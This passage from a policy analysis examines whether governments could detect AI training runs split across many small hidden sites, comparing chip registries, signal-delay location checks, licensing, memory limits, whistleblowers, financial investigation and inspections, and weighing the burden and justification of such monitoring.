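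MIRI's proposed agreement would start with a search for existing chips. MIRI expects governments to find a very large share of them, but the small remainder could be enough for a decentralized network. If governments found 99 percent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, 150,000 would still be missing. Rahman's largest network would need half of those chips, and the 34-site network for the EU threshold would need about 0.4 percent of them.

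The missing chips would belong to many owners, though, and a developer would have to buy them without any seller reporting the sale. A good registry would therefore make a network of thousands of sites very hard to assemble. It would do much less to stop someone from collecting the 32 chips needed for a run just above MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Experience with export controls suggests that the gaps could be large. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, six times as many as Rahman's largest network needs. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that it can be diverted at each sale. A registry would cover all these sales, but dishonest sellers could make false entries, so officials would also need a way to check where the chips are.

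### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can prove that it is near a trusted computer by answering a message quickly. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this as the most promising approach. The trusted computer, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes.

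Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most:

d = 300 km × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives its reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 1,500 km, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, whatever equipment its owner uses. A reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds, or 38 through fiber, where light is a third slower.

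A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Shanghai, and busy networks or indirect cables may explain the delay. Regulators would therefore need landmark servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

IAPS notes that delay is harder to fake than GPS but much less precise. Its precision is good enough for export controls, where the main question is which country a chip is in. To find sub-threshold training, a government also needs to know how many chips share a building. A direct fiber between two sites 15 km apart adds only 0.15 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary variation in internet delay can easily exceed that. A delay test might show that 544 chips are near the same city but not whether they are in one building or 34. To find that out, the government would need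 a registry with exact addresses and visits to some of them.

Rahman thinks location verification would rule out distributed training if enough chips had it. Chips at the hidden sites would have to report their location or stop responding, and the authorities would notice a large number of unresponsive chips. But chips also stop responding when they break or their owners retire them. If this happened to 1 percent of 10 million registered chips each year, officials would have 100,000 unresponsive chips to explain, compared with the 544 chips in the 34-site network. They would need proof that owners had retired their old chips.

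*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, which would let another machine answer in its place. The paper proposes identifying chips by the physical characteristics of their hardware instead.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared signal delay with other ways of locating chips, including physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and GPS. They judged only physical inspections and signal delay to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. That result applies to smuggling, and inspections would probably do better in a search for small sites within one country, because signal delay isn't precise enough to distinguish neighboring buildings.

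### What chips report today

Rahman wrote in May 2026 that current hardware lacked location verification and that many existing chips could never get it. Nvidia has since made some progress toward adding it. On November 30, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for US export audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, a small fraction of those in use.

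*Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes an Nvidia tool for locating chips. The owner installs a program through which Nvidia receives data on each chip's temperature, power use, workload and network connections. The program can't switch a chip off. Nvidia hasn't disclosed how the tool determines location, although its representatives have said that signal delays can give an approximate position.

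Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the last two support cryptographic proof of a chip's identity. This is a serious gap for detecting split-up runs, because Rahman's cheapest networks use H100s and GH200s, which are Hopper chips, and A100s, which are older still. Nvidia also hasn't said when owners of chips it has already sold would have to join. Because the owner has to install the program, it is more likely to expose a cloud company that has lost track of its chips than a developer who was hiding from the start.

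The proposed US Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on March 26, 2026. A July news item in *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's annual defense bill would include the act. The act had not become law by November 18, when Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) reported that negotiations over the defense bill were continuing and that the final text was due in December.

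The wording has become looser. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) required exported chips to have a mechanism "that permits location verification". The version the House committee approved in March requires a mechanism that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and could accept periodic visits by auditors instead of signals from the chip. Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the evidence.

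For decentralized training, the more important limitation is that the bill covers only chips exported or transferred abroad, so a developer in the United States who uses chips bought there would face no check under it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association has also questioned whether the bill is workable, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's cosponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, at least for new chips.

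Even perfect location tracking would not show what a chip is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be providing ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Similarly, a registry could list every site in a hidden network without revealing that the sites were training one model.

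### Chips that need permission to run

With expiring licenses, often called offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid license, which its owner must regularly renew with an authority. If licenses lasted 30 days, Rahman's hidden developer would need about 25 renewals for every chip over a 740-day run. A chip that fell out of the registry would soon stop working, even if the authority hadn't found it.

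Requiring renewable licenses for chips would be a much stronger control than location verification, but the licensing authority would still have to decide whom to refuse. A developer who registered each site under a different company could keep renewing the licenses unless someone noticed what the sites were doing. The system would also fail if a developer could tamper with the part of the chip that checks licenses.

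No current US law requires such licenses, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't either. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that keeps the bill from requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper export license, and Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce stricter legislation in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip.

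A related proposal, called Fixed set, would let chips exchange data at high speed only within a group that the authority had approved. Rahman says this would directly block the communication between sites that DiLoCo needs. That is doubtful, because low-communication training can run over slow links between sites, which the proposal wouldn't restrict. The sites Rahman describes can use links with less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of those inside a modern data center.

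Fixed set could still help enforce MIRI's size limit on each site, though it wouldn't prevent many small sites from working together. Each site needs fast links among its own chips to hold a large model, so a limit of 16 chips per group would stop an owner from secretly connecting more chips into one cluster.

### A limit on memory

MIRI's original limit of 16 H100-equivalents counted computing speed but not memory, which determines how large a model a site can train. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a developer could use them to train a much larger model than 16 H100s could while staying within the limit.

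The next table compares three sites from Rahman's study. For each site, the last column gives the training compute of the best single-site model that the site's largest model could match, even with unlimited data. These figures come from the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted.

| Site | Speed (H100-equivalents) | Memory | Largest model (weights) | Ceiling on quality (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
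| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | 91 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 16 GH200s | 16 | 2,304 GB | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 50 A100s | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | 250 billion | 2.8 × 10^26 |

All three sites are about equally fast, but the A100s can hold a model almost three times as large as the H100s can. Adding sites doesn't allow a larger model unless the developer splits the model between them.

In April 2026, MIRI amended its definition to also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A site would have to register if it exceeded either limit. This would lower the maximum size of a model at an unregistered site to about 91 billion weights. The developer could accept a smaller, heavily overtrained model or split a larger one between sites. Rahman estimates that matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites.

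MIRI's two publications give different figures for how much the amendment adds to the cost. According to the April post, it nearly doubles the cost, while according to Rahman's May paper, it adds roughly 50 percent for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The post refers more vaguely to "frontier-scale models", so the two figures may describe different cases. Rahman's figure is more useful because it applies to a stated amount of training compute.

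Five times as many sites would cost only 50 percent more, probably because each site would be smaller. The memory limit allows 16 A100s per site instead of 50, so five times as many sites would need only 1.6 times as many chips. However, the cheapest 10^25 network in the paper uses GH200s. The limit allows eight of those per site instead of 16, so five times as many sites would need 2.5 times as many chips. The 50 percent figure could therefore be too low for that network, unless the developer found a cheaper arrangement.

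The paper also gives two different memory limits. It recommends 1,280 GB but later says that only clusters with at least 4,000 GB, usually 17 or more AI chips, would have to register. The 4,000 GB figure is almost certainly a mistake. Seventeen H100s have 1,360 GB, just above the recommended limit, while 4,000 GB is the total memory of the 50-chip A100 site that the amendment is meant to cover.

The amendment, which MIRI says closes the distributed training loophole, would affect only some of Rahman's cases. The two-site run that breaks MIRI's own ban at 10^24 FLOP and the 4,706-site run both already use 16 H100s per site, with exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so they would cost the same as before. The amendment would affect the cases in between, where the cheapest sites use chips with more memory.

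### More sites and more witnesses

A small, trusted team could in principle run a secret data center in a single secure building, but a network of hundreds of sites needs people to buy the equipment, rent the rooms, and install and repair the machines. Rahman argues that whistleblower programs are well suited to this problem because any of these people could report the network.

The chance that someone reports a training run grows quickly with the number of people who know about it. If each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent with five people, 39 percent with 50 and over 99 percent with 500. The 1 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that everyone knows enough to report something. A technician who replaces broken servers may not know what the machines are training.

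The argument is strongest for the largest networks. The 4,706-site network would need a considerable staff just to repair its roughly 27,000 hardware failures, whereas a handful of people could run two sites.

Rewards give people a reason to take the risk of reporting. Rahman uses as a model the whistleblower program of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, protects them from retaliation and has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for violations of US export controls. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a person whose information led to a fine of more than $1 million would receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. People who aren't US citizens would also qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad.

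The bill isn't law yet. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. FastDemocracy also records that a House committee approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, but the full House doesn't appear to have voted on it. Representative Tom Kean has also offered the text as an amendment to a larger bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*.

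The act would reward reports of smuggled chips, but not reports of secret training on legally purchased ones. Rahman recommends a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. That program would need different terms, because the existing ones pay a reward only when the fine exceeds $1 million. California's law on frontier models sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so a person who reported a single violation would get nothing under those terms.

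Whistleblower programs can do little to expose a secret project run by a foreign government, because its staff may be loyal, frightened or unable to contact anyone abroad. Rahman therefore recommends combining such programs with other measures.

### Following the money

Financial investigators could search bank records, customs forms and sellers' invoices for the purchases that a hidden network requires, and audit organizations suspected of hiding AI hardware. Rahman says purchases costing millions to billions of dollars are easy to detect when private organizations in market economies make them.

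This argument is convincing for the upper end of that range. A company that spent $441 million on chips for the 625-site network would leave records with banks, suppliers and landlords, and few organizations could explain why they needed so much hardware. But the two-site run costs $1.6 million, an ordinary purchase for a mid-sized company or a university. The 34-site network costs about $900,000 per site, so if seemingly unrelated buyers each equipped one site, an investigator would have to connect their purchases.

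Chip smuggling offers mixed evidence of how well investigators can do this. Indictments and news investigations have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, Feldgoise told Tavenner. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government. But nobody knows how many schemes remain undetected. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the Bureau of Industry and Security has extremely limited resources.

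Smugglers also have to move their chips across a border, which creates customs records and gives officials a place to search. But a domestic developer could buy chips legally and not register them. Investigators would then need sales records from manufacturers and resellers, so financial investigation would work much better alongside a chip registry.

### Inspections at short notice

A challenge inspection is a visit that the owner of a site can't refuse and has little time to prepare for. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could demand inspections at random or because they suspected a particular site. Rahman cites the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year under a treaty that took effect in 2011.

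That precedent shows that rivals can agree to intrusive visits, but the nuclear inspectors went to facilities that both countries had declared, and a hidden training site would be undeclared. At 18 visits a year, inspectors could never find thousands of small sites by searching at random, so they would have to choose where to go using tips, financial records or gaps in the registry.

Once inspectors have found one site, having spread out the run becomes a disadvantage for the developer. A replica must exchange updates to take part in the training, so its machines may contain the addresses of other sites or of a server they all use. In the 34-site case, every site also holds a complete copy of the model. MIRI thinks inspectors could use such evidence to uncover the whole network, but acknowledges that a developer could make the connections harder to trace.

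Rahman recommends inspecting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because training runs that use methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing some of their replicas. If inspectors shut down one site and then spent weeks looking for the next, the operators could continue training at the remaining sites or dispose of the evidence.

Nothing comparable exists for AI today. US officials check some foreign buyers of advanced chips, and Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers to confirm that its products are still where they should be. These checks can reveal missing chips, but they don't give anyone the right to enter a building a developer has never declared.

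### How the measures compare

Rahman rated several of these measures by how effective they would be if governments adopted them. The table's last column also shows whether each measure could work on chips that owners already have.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Registry: yes. Location: some chips |
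| Expiring licenses | Not rated | Not rated | Mostly no |
| Limits on communication | Not rated | Not rated | Mostly no |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Yes |
| Financial investigation | Not rated | Not rated | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |

The ratings are judgments and don't include estimates of how often each measure would catch a hidden run. They also don't distinguish between large and small networks, which makes the "high" rating for whistleblower programs too generous for a run at two sites. The "medium" rating for the memory limit against states also looks generous. If the limit raised the cost of the EU-threshold run from $31 million to about $46 million, few governments would change their plans. The limit might still expose a government's project by forcing it to use more sites.

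Rahman draws partly on *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), in which Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a country that defeated one would still have to get past the others. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

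The two lists agree on chip features, whistleblowers and conventional intelligence, but they address different problems. Baker and colleagues are mainly concerned with large-scale AI development, where inspectors can attach devices to known chips to find out what they are doing. Rahman is concerned with chips that must first be found. A monitoring device could reveal that a registered site was secretly helping to train a prohibited model, which knowing the site's location would not, but inspectors can't install one at a site they don't know about. The memory limit has no equivalent among the six layers because it doesn't detect anything by itself. It makes evasion require more hardware and people, which gives the other measures more to detect.

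Whistleblower programs, financial investigations, inspections and a chip registry could start without any change to the chips, although existing chips would be much harder to register than new ones leaving a factory. Expiring licenses and communication limits would mostly have to wait for new hardware, since Rahman says owners can't add them to existing chips that lack the right firmware (the basic software built into a device).

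Even if every chip sold from tomorrow had perfect tracking, the millions already in use would remain a possible source of hidden computing power for years. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and six years later it was still the cheapest choice for Rahman's 625-site network. Low-communication training can also combine different kinds of chips in the same run, so a developer could add old, untracked chips to new ones that officially have another purpose.

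## How intrusive would the monitoring be, and is it justified?

Monitoring a few dozen very large buildings hardly affects anyone outside the AI industry, but extending it to every chip that could contribute to a training run could affect almost everyone who owns a computer. How much a government would have to monitor depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, which falls as training methods improve.

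### Who each regime would affect

The table orders five possible regimes by what they require of people outside the large AI companies. Each would probably include the ones above it.

| Regime | What it requires | Who it newly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Watching large sites | Satellite images, power records, registration of big facilities | Owners and operators of a few dozen large data centers |
| Cloud records | Identity checks and shared totals of what each customer rents | Companies, universities and others that rent many chips |
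| Registry of data-center chips | A report of every purchase, sale, move and retirement | Resellers and anyone who owns even one such chip |
| Inspection of small clusters | Entry at short notice to places that may hold a few dozen chips | Ordinary businesses and landlords, some with no AI chips at all |
| Control of consumer hardware | Registration, licenses or built-in limits for graphics cards | Gamers, designers, students and most computer buyers |

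Depending on its threshold, cloud monitoring could affect only customers with around 1,000 H100s or almost anyone who rents two AI servers. Lawfare notes that this kind of monitoring raises privacy concerns. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But the software's accuracy falls when developers spread a run over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

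Rahman rates the burden on people who aren't hiding anything as "low" for a chip registry, a memory limit and challenge inspections, and "medium" for monitoring internet traffic. The 1,280 GB memory limit would not affect research workstations with four to eight chips, single servers with 640 GB, or rendering farms.

That list of exemptions already looks dated. A current Nvidia server with eight B200 chips has about 1,440 GB of memory and the speed of roughly 18 H100s, so a university department that bought one would exceed both of MIRI's limits and could run it only in a monitored facility. The burden would also grow as chips get cheaper. Rahman reports that computing speed per dollar improves by 37 percent a year. At that rate, the speed of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $100,000 after five years and $21,000 after ten. MIRI's agreement aims to slow this progress,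 but if a government adopted only the registration rule, the rule would cover more people every year.

The burden of inspections depends on how often inspectors' suspicions are wrong. If one in ten were correct, finding all 34 sites in Rahman's scenario for the EU threshold would take 340 visits, 306 of them to innocent people.

MIRI's plan would also affect people who own no chips, because it restricts research that makes AI more capable or makes distributed training easier. Limiting what people may study is a different kind of intrusion from registering a machine. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that governments could track researchers and regularly interview them about their work.

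Less intrusive tools for checking small sites may eventually exist. A meter inside each chip could count operations without revealing what the owner was computing. But Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### Three guesses about how much compute is dangerous

Nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Whether an efficient single-site run would need 10^24, 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP, a decentralized run would need the same amount of quality-adjusted compute.

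| Compute needed (FLOP) | Several large company sites | Open network | Sites too small to report | Monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Easily | Probably | Yes, with two sites | Chip registry and inspections, which could still miss it |
| 10^26 | Easily | Only with several hundred times more compute | Not in any case Rahman modeled | Large sites, cloud records and a chip registry |
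| 10^28 | Yes, for the richest companies | No | No | Large sites, with their compute added together |

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take the Stargate Abilene data center about 40 minutes at 40 percent of its rated speed. Covenant-72B used about half as many operations. An open network would need perhaps 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the same result, because Google's scaling law implies that averaging 20 replicas wastes about half the compute. At the Covenant-72B network's speed, that would take nine months. A hidden developer would need only two small sites and $1.6 million. Monitoring would therefore have to account for groups of a few dozen chips, and a small gap in the registry would defeat it.

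A ban at this level would also come after some models above it had already been released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and anyone can download the weights of both. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists the strength of current models and likely algorithmic progress among the considerations behind the thresholds. The agreement would require approval for training runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, which would include some models with only 2 billion weights.

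Abilene could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days. Even if an open network lost only half of its operations to averaging, it would need more than 400 times as many as were used for Covenant-72B. That exceeds Epoch AI's estimate for a network the size of Folding@home, but is within its estimate for one that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin.

The largest hidden network Rahman considers has 4,706 sites and reaches only 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP after the adjustment for quality. A government could therefore concentrate on large sites, cloud customers and big chip purchases, leave gaming computers alone, and inspect small premises only when it had a specific reason.

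A training run of 10^28 FLOP would use about 20 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. It would take around 200 days on Colossus 2, or 20 days on the network of 23 sites that Epoch imagined. It would also require more than three times the compute that Epoch considers possible for an open network with Bitcoin-scale investment. A hidden developer would need more than 12,000 sites for two years, even if spreading out the work did not reduce efficiency. Monitoring large data centers would therefore be enough at this scale, as long as inspectors added up the contributions of linked sites.

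These cases explain much of the disagreement about monitoring. Someone who expects danger to begin only at 10^28 FLOP has little reason to want inspections of small offices. But Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so anyone who thinks such models are already close to dangerous can't rely on monitoring designed for runs a hundred times larger.

### How quickly the requirement falls

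Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures progress in AI software by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Its best guess is ten times less, including gains in later training such as reinforcement learning, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Other estimates vary widely:

- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study.
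- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of six, but its results for three families of models range from one (no progress) to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 60 for matching a capability that another model has already reached.

The next table uses Epoch's range. The last row assumes a gaming card one-fifth as fast as an H100. Running for a year at 40 percent of its full speed, the card could perform about 2.5 × 10^21 operations.

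| Fall in compute needed | At 2 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10^28 to 10^26, or from 10^26 to 10^24 | 6.6 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
| From 10^28 to 10^24 | 13.3 years | 4 years | 2.4 years |
| From 10^26 to one gaming card running for a year | 15 years | 4.6 years | 2.7 years |

If Epoch's best guess is right, monitoring sufficient for the 10^26 case would be inadequate two years later. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A government would then have to control consumer hardware or give up on preventing the training.

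The last row is much less credible than the first because a gaming card has little memory and some improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such improvements: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and finding a better balance between model size and data. Epoch AI explains that in the paper's experiments the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that the improvement would have been much smaller without more compute.

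This evidence is also limited, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the study extrapolated its results to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress came from better data, which may help small developers too. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A hidden developer with access to a strong model's answers could reduce its training compute in a similar way.

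### Is tighter registration worth its burden?

MIRI's researchers think the monitoring is justified. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller risks. They consider registration feasible because AI chips are expensive and specialized, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them. They also want the rules to apply worldwide. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

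Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and the agreement could create openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current course is riskier in that respect.

A critic could accept the 10 percent figure and still doubt that the agreement would reduce it. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that rival governments wouldn't trust one another enough to stop, and that nobody could force a large country to comply. Smaller countries and companies would then bear the burden of monitoring while the most powerful developers continued their work.

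Barnett argues for building the monitoring now, while it is still fairly cheap, so that governments can restrain AI later if they decide to. He also recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging those buyers to use the cloud instead. This would make chips easier to track, but universities and startups would depend even more on a few large companies.

A chip registry is the easiest of MIRI's measures to justify, because it would also help against smuggling and mostly requires owners to file reports. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and limits on research are much harder to defend to anyone who doesn't share MIRI's view of the risk.

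### Does splitting a run defeat compute thresholds?

The AI policy writer Dean Ball made this argument in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He already considered compute thresholds a poor basis for lasting rules. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. Raising it leaves out capable models, because later models can do more with less compute. Ball noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on key benchmarks.

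Decentralized training also makes it possible to hide a run's size. Ball argues that if cloud providers have to check only customers above some threshold, developers can learn from the rule how small to keep each piece of a run to avoid the checks. He fears that, as in the War on Drugs, attempts to control AI will drive its development out of sight. He would rather governments accept that they don't control AI, build institutions that can keep order as it spreads, and learn to use it well themselves.

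Ball was unsure whether developers could train one model across different companies' data centers or on different types of chips. Later work has removed much of that doubt. Macrocosmos has trained a model in five rented data centers, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo has combined two generations of chips.

Defenders of thresholds reply that their main purpose is to determine who should be exempt from a rule. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says they let regulators target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers, although compute is an imprecise measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes efficiency gains as gradual progress rather than "an active circumvention".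 Regulators could therefore revise the thresholds as efficiency improves, though they would have to do so often if it improved tenfold each year.

Ball's objection works well against thresholds that apply to each customer or site separately, but less well against the EU's and California's rules, which count a model's total compute wherever the training took place. Honest developers can still learn from a total-compute threshold what they have to do, but a government needs other tools to find the dishonest ones.

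### Would governments have to control all computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that AI is a set of applications that grew out of computing in general, not a separate thing to govern. He argues that AI governance would require control over data, chips, networks, cloud services and software, and that this would harm free expression, competition and innovation. He concludes in *It's just distributed computing* that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". He would regulate particular applications instead.

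The Internet Governance Project, a group to which Mueller belongs, says an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. Separately, it warns that national security claims tend to strengthen the state at the expense of individual rights. It gives the example of the US government, which classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and then spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians.

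A registry of data-center chips would partly answer Mueller, because it would not involve phones, home computers or the contents of anyone's messages. A reader who replied to Ball on Hyperdimensional argues that controlling chips is the gentlest way to enforce a rule, because ideas are hard to control and people have rights, but a government can shut off a company's data center without jailing its employees.

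Mueller's description greatly exaggerates what a government would need in the 10^28 case. It fits the 10^24 case much better. MIRI's plan for that case already combines chip tracking, inspections and limits on research, and further progress in algorithms would add pressure to control consumer hardware. Regulating applications would avoid most of this intrusion and could work well for products such as hiring software or medical devices. But it would do little about a secret developer who never offers a product, or a model that causes harm before anyone sells it.

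### What decentralized training could offer

Kryś and colleagues describe benefits of decentralized training that strict monitoring might put at risk. People and companies hold far more data than they are willing to give AI developers, including conversations, car sensor readings and security video. Decentralized methods could train a model on this data without sending it to a central company. These models might be more personal or better suited to local conditions, and countries could cooperate on training while keeping their data within their borders.

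The largest open runs haven't really tested the idea of keeping data in place. Contributors to Covenant-72B, for example, downloaded their training data from shared storage. Keeping data in place doesn't guarantee privacy either, because a model's updates can reveal something about the data used to compute them.

Kryś and colleagues also hope that cheap, collectively owned models could prevent a few companies or countries from holding too much power. Ball points out that most universities have at most a few hundred AI chips, and that they could do much more by combining them. So far, though, the biggest open run has required expensive data-center servers. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful new method and have far more chips. Open networks may therefore offer people a less capable alternative to the leading models.

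Universities could still pool their chips if they had to list them in a registry. Barnett's proposal to move small buyers to the cloud would be more damaging, since it would leave fewer independent owners to form a network.

### Could society tolerate a gap?

Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training doesn't reduce the amount of compute a model needs. It only changes how developers can combine their chips, so export controls and other limits on compute still matter. They also support research on making society more resilient.

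Some gap in monitoring may be unavoidable. Epoch AI warns that open networks limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers, and expects efficiency gains to keep these networks from falling very far behind. The best reply is that this limit matters only if the models below it are dangerous. If they aren't, a government can ignore small runs and watch the large ones.

The case for tolerating a gap in monitoring is that if hidden and open runs reach a dangerous capability years after the leading companies do, defenders can use the earlier models to find weaknesses, repair software and prepare for misuse. Rahman's largest hidden network has about one twenty-fourth of Grok 4's compute after the adjustment for quality, and Covenant-72B had about a thousandth. The table shows how long software progress alone would take to make up these differences.

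| Developer's compute | At 2 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman's largest hidden network | 4.6 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| A run the size of Covenant-72B | 10 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |

Training would delay the hidden network by up to two more years. Growth in open networks would shorten their delay, and any improvements that help only large runs would lengthen it. At Epoch's best guess, defenders would have a few years. That could be long enough to fix a lot of software, but it is a short time for rebuilding public health systems or power grids.

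Delay also helps only if defenders recognize the danger and have a workable defense. Barnett argues that governments may realize they have passed a point of no return only afterward. Epoch AI describes the worry that soon after the best models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. Finding a weakness before attackers do is much less useful if nobody can fix it quickly.

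A leak or public release of a frontier model's weights would end the delay immediately. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Developers make many copies during training, and no one has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. If the model could do AI research, its users might also speed up algorithmic progress without another large training run.

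Rahman assumes that training efficiency would improve by only 50 percent a year under MIRI's agreement. At that rate, the largest hidden network would need almost eight years to match Grok 4, so limiting research could delay a hidden developer much longer than limiting chips alone. But if leading companies stopped training, the defenders would have no newer models of their own, and a hidden developer who surpassed the best existing models would be ahead of them.
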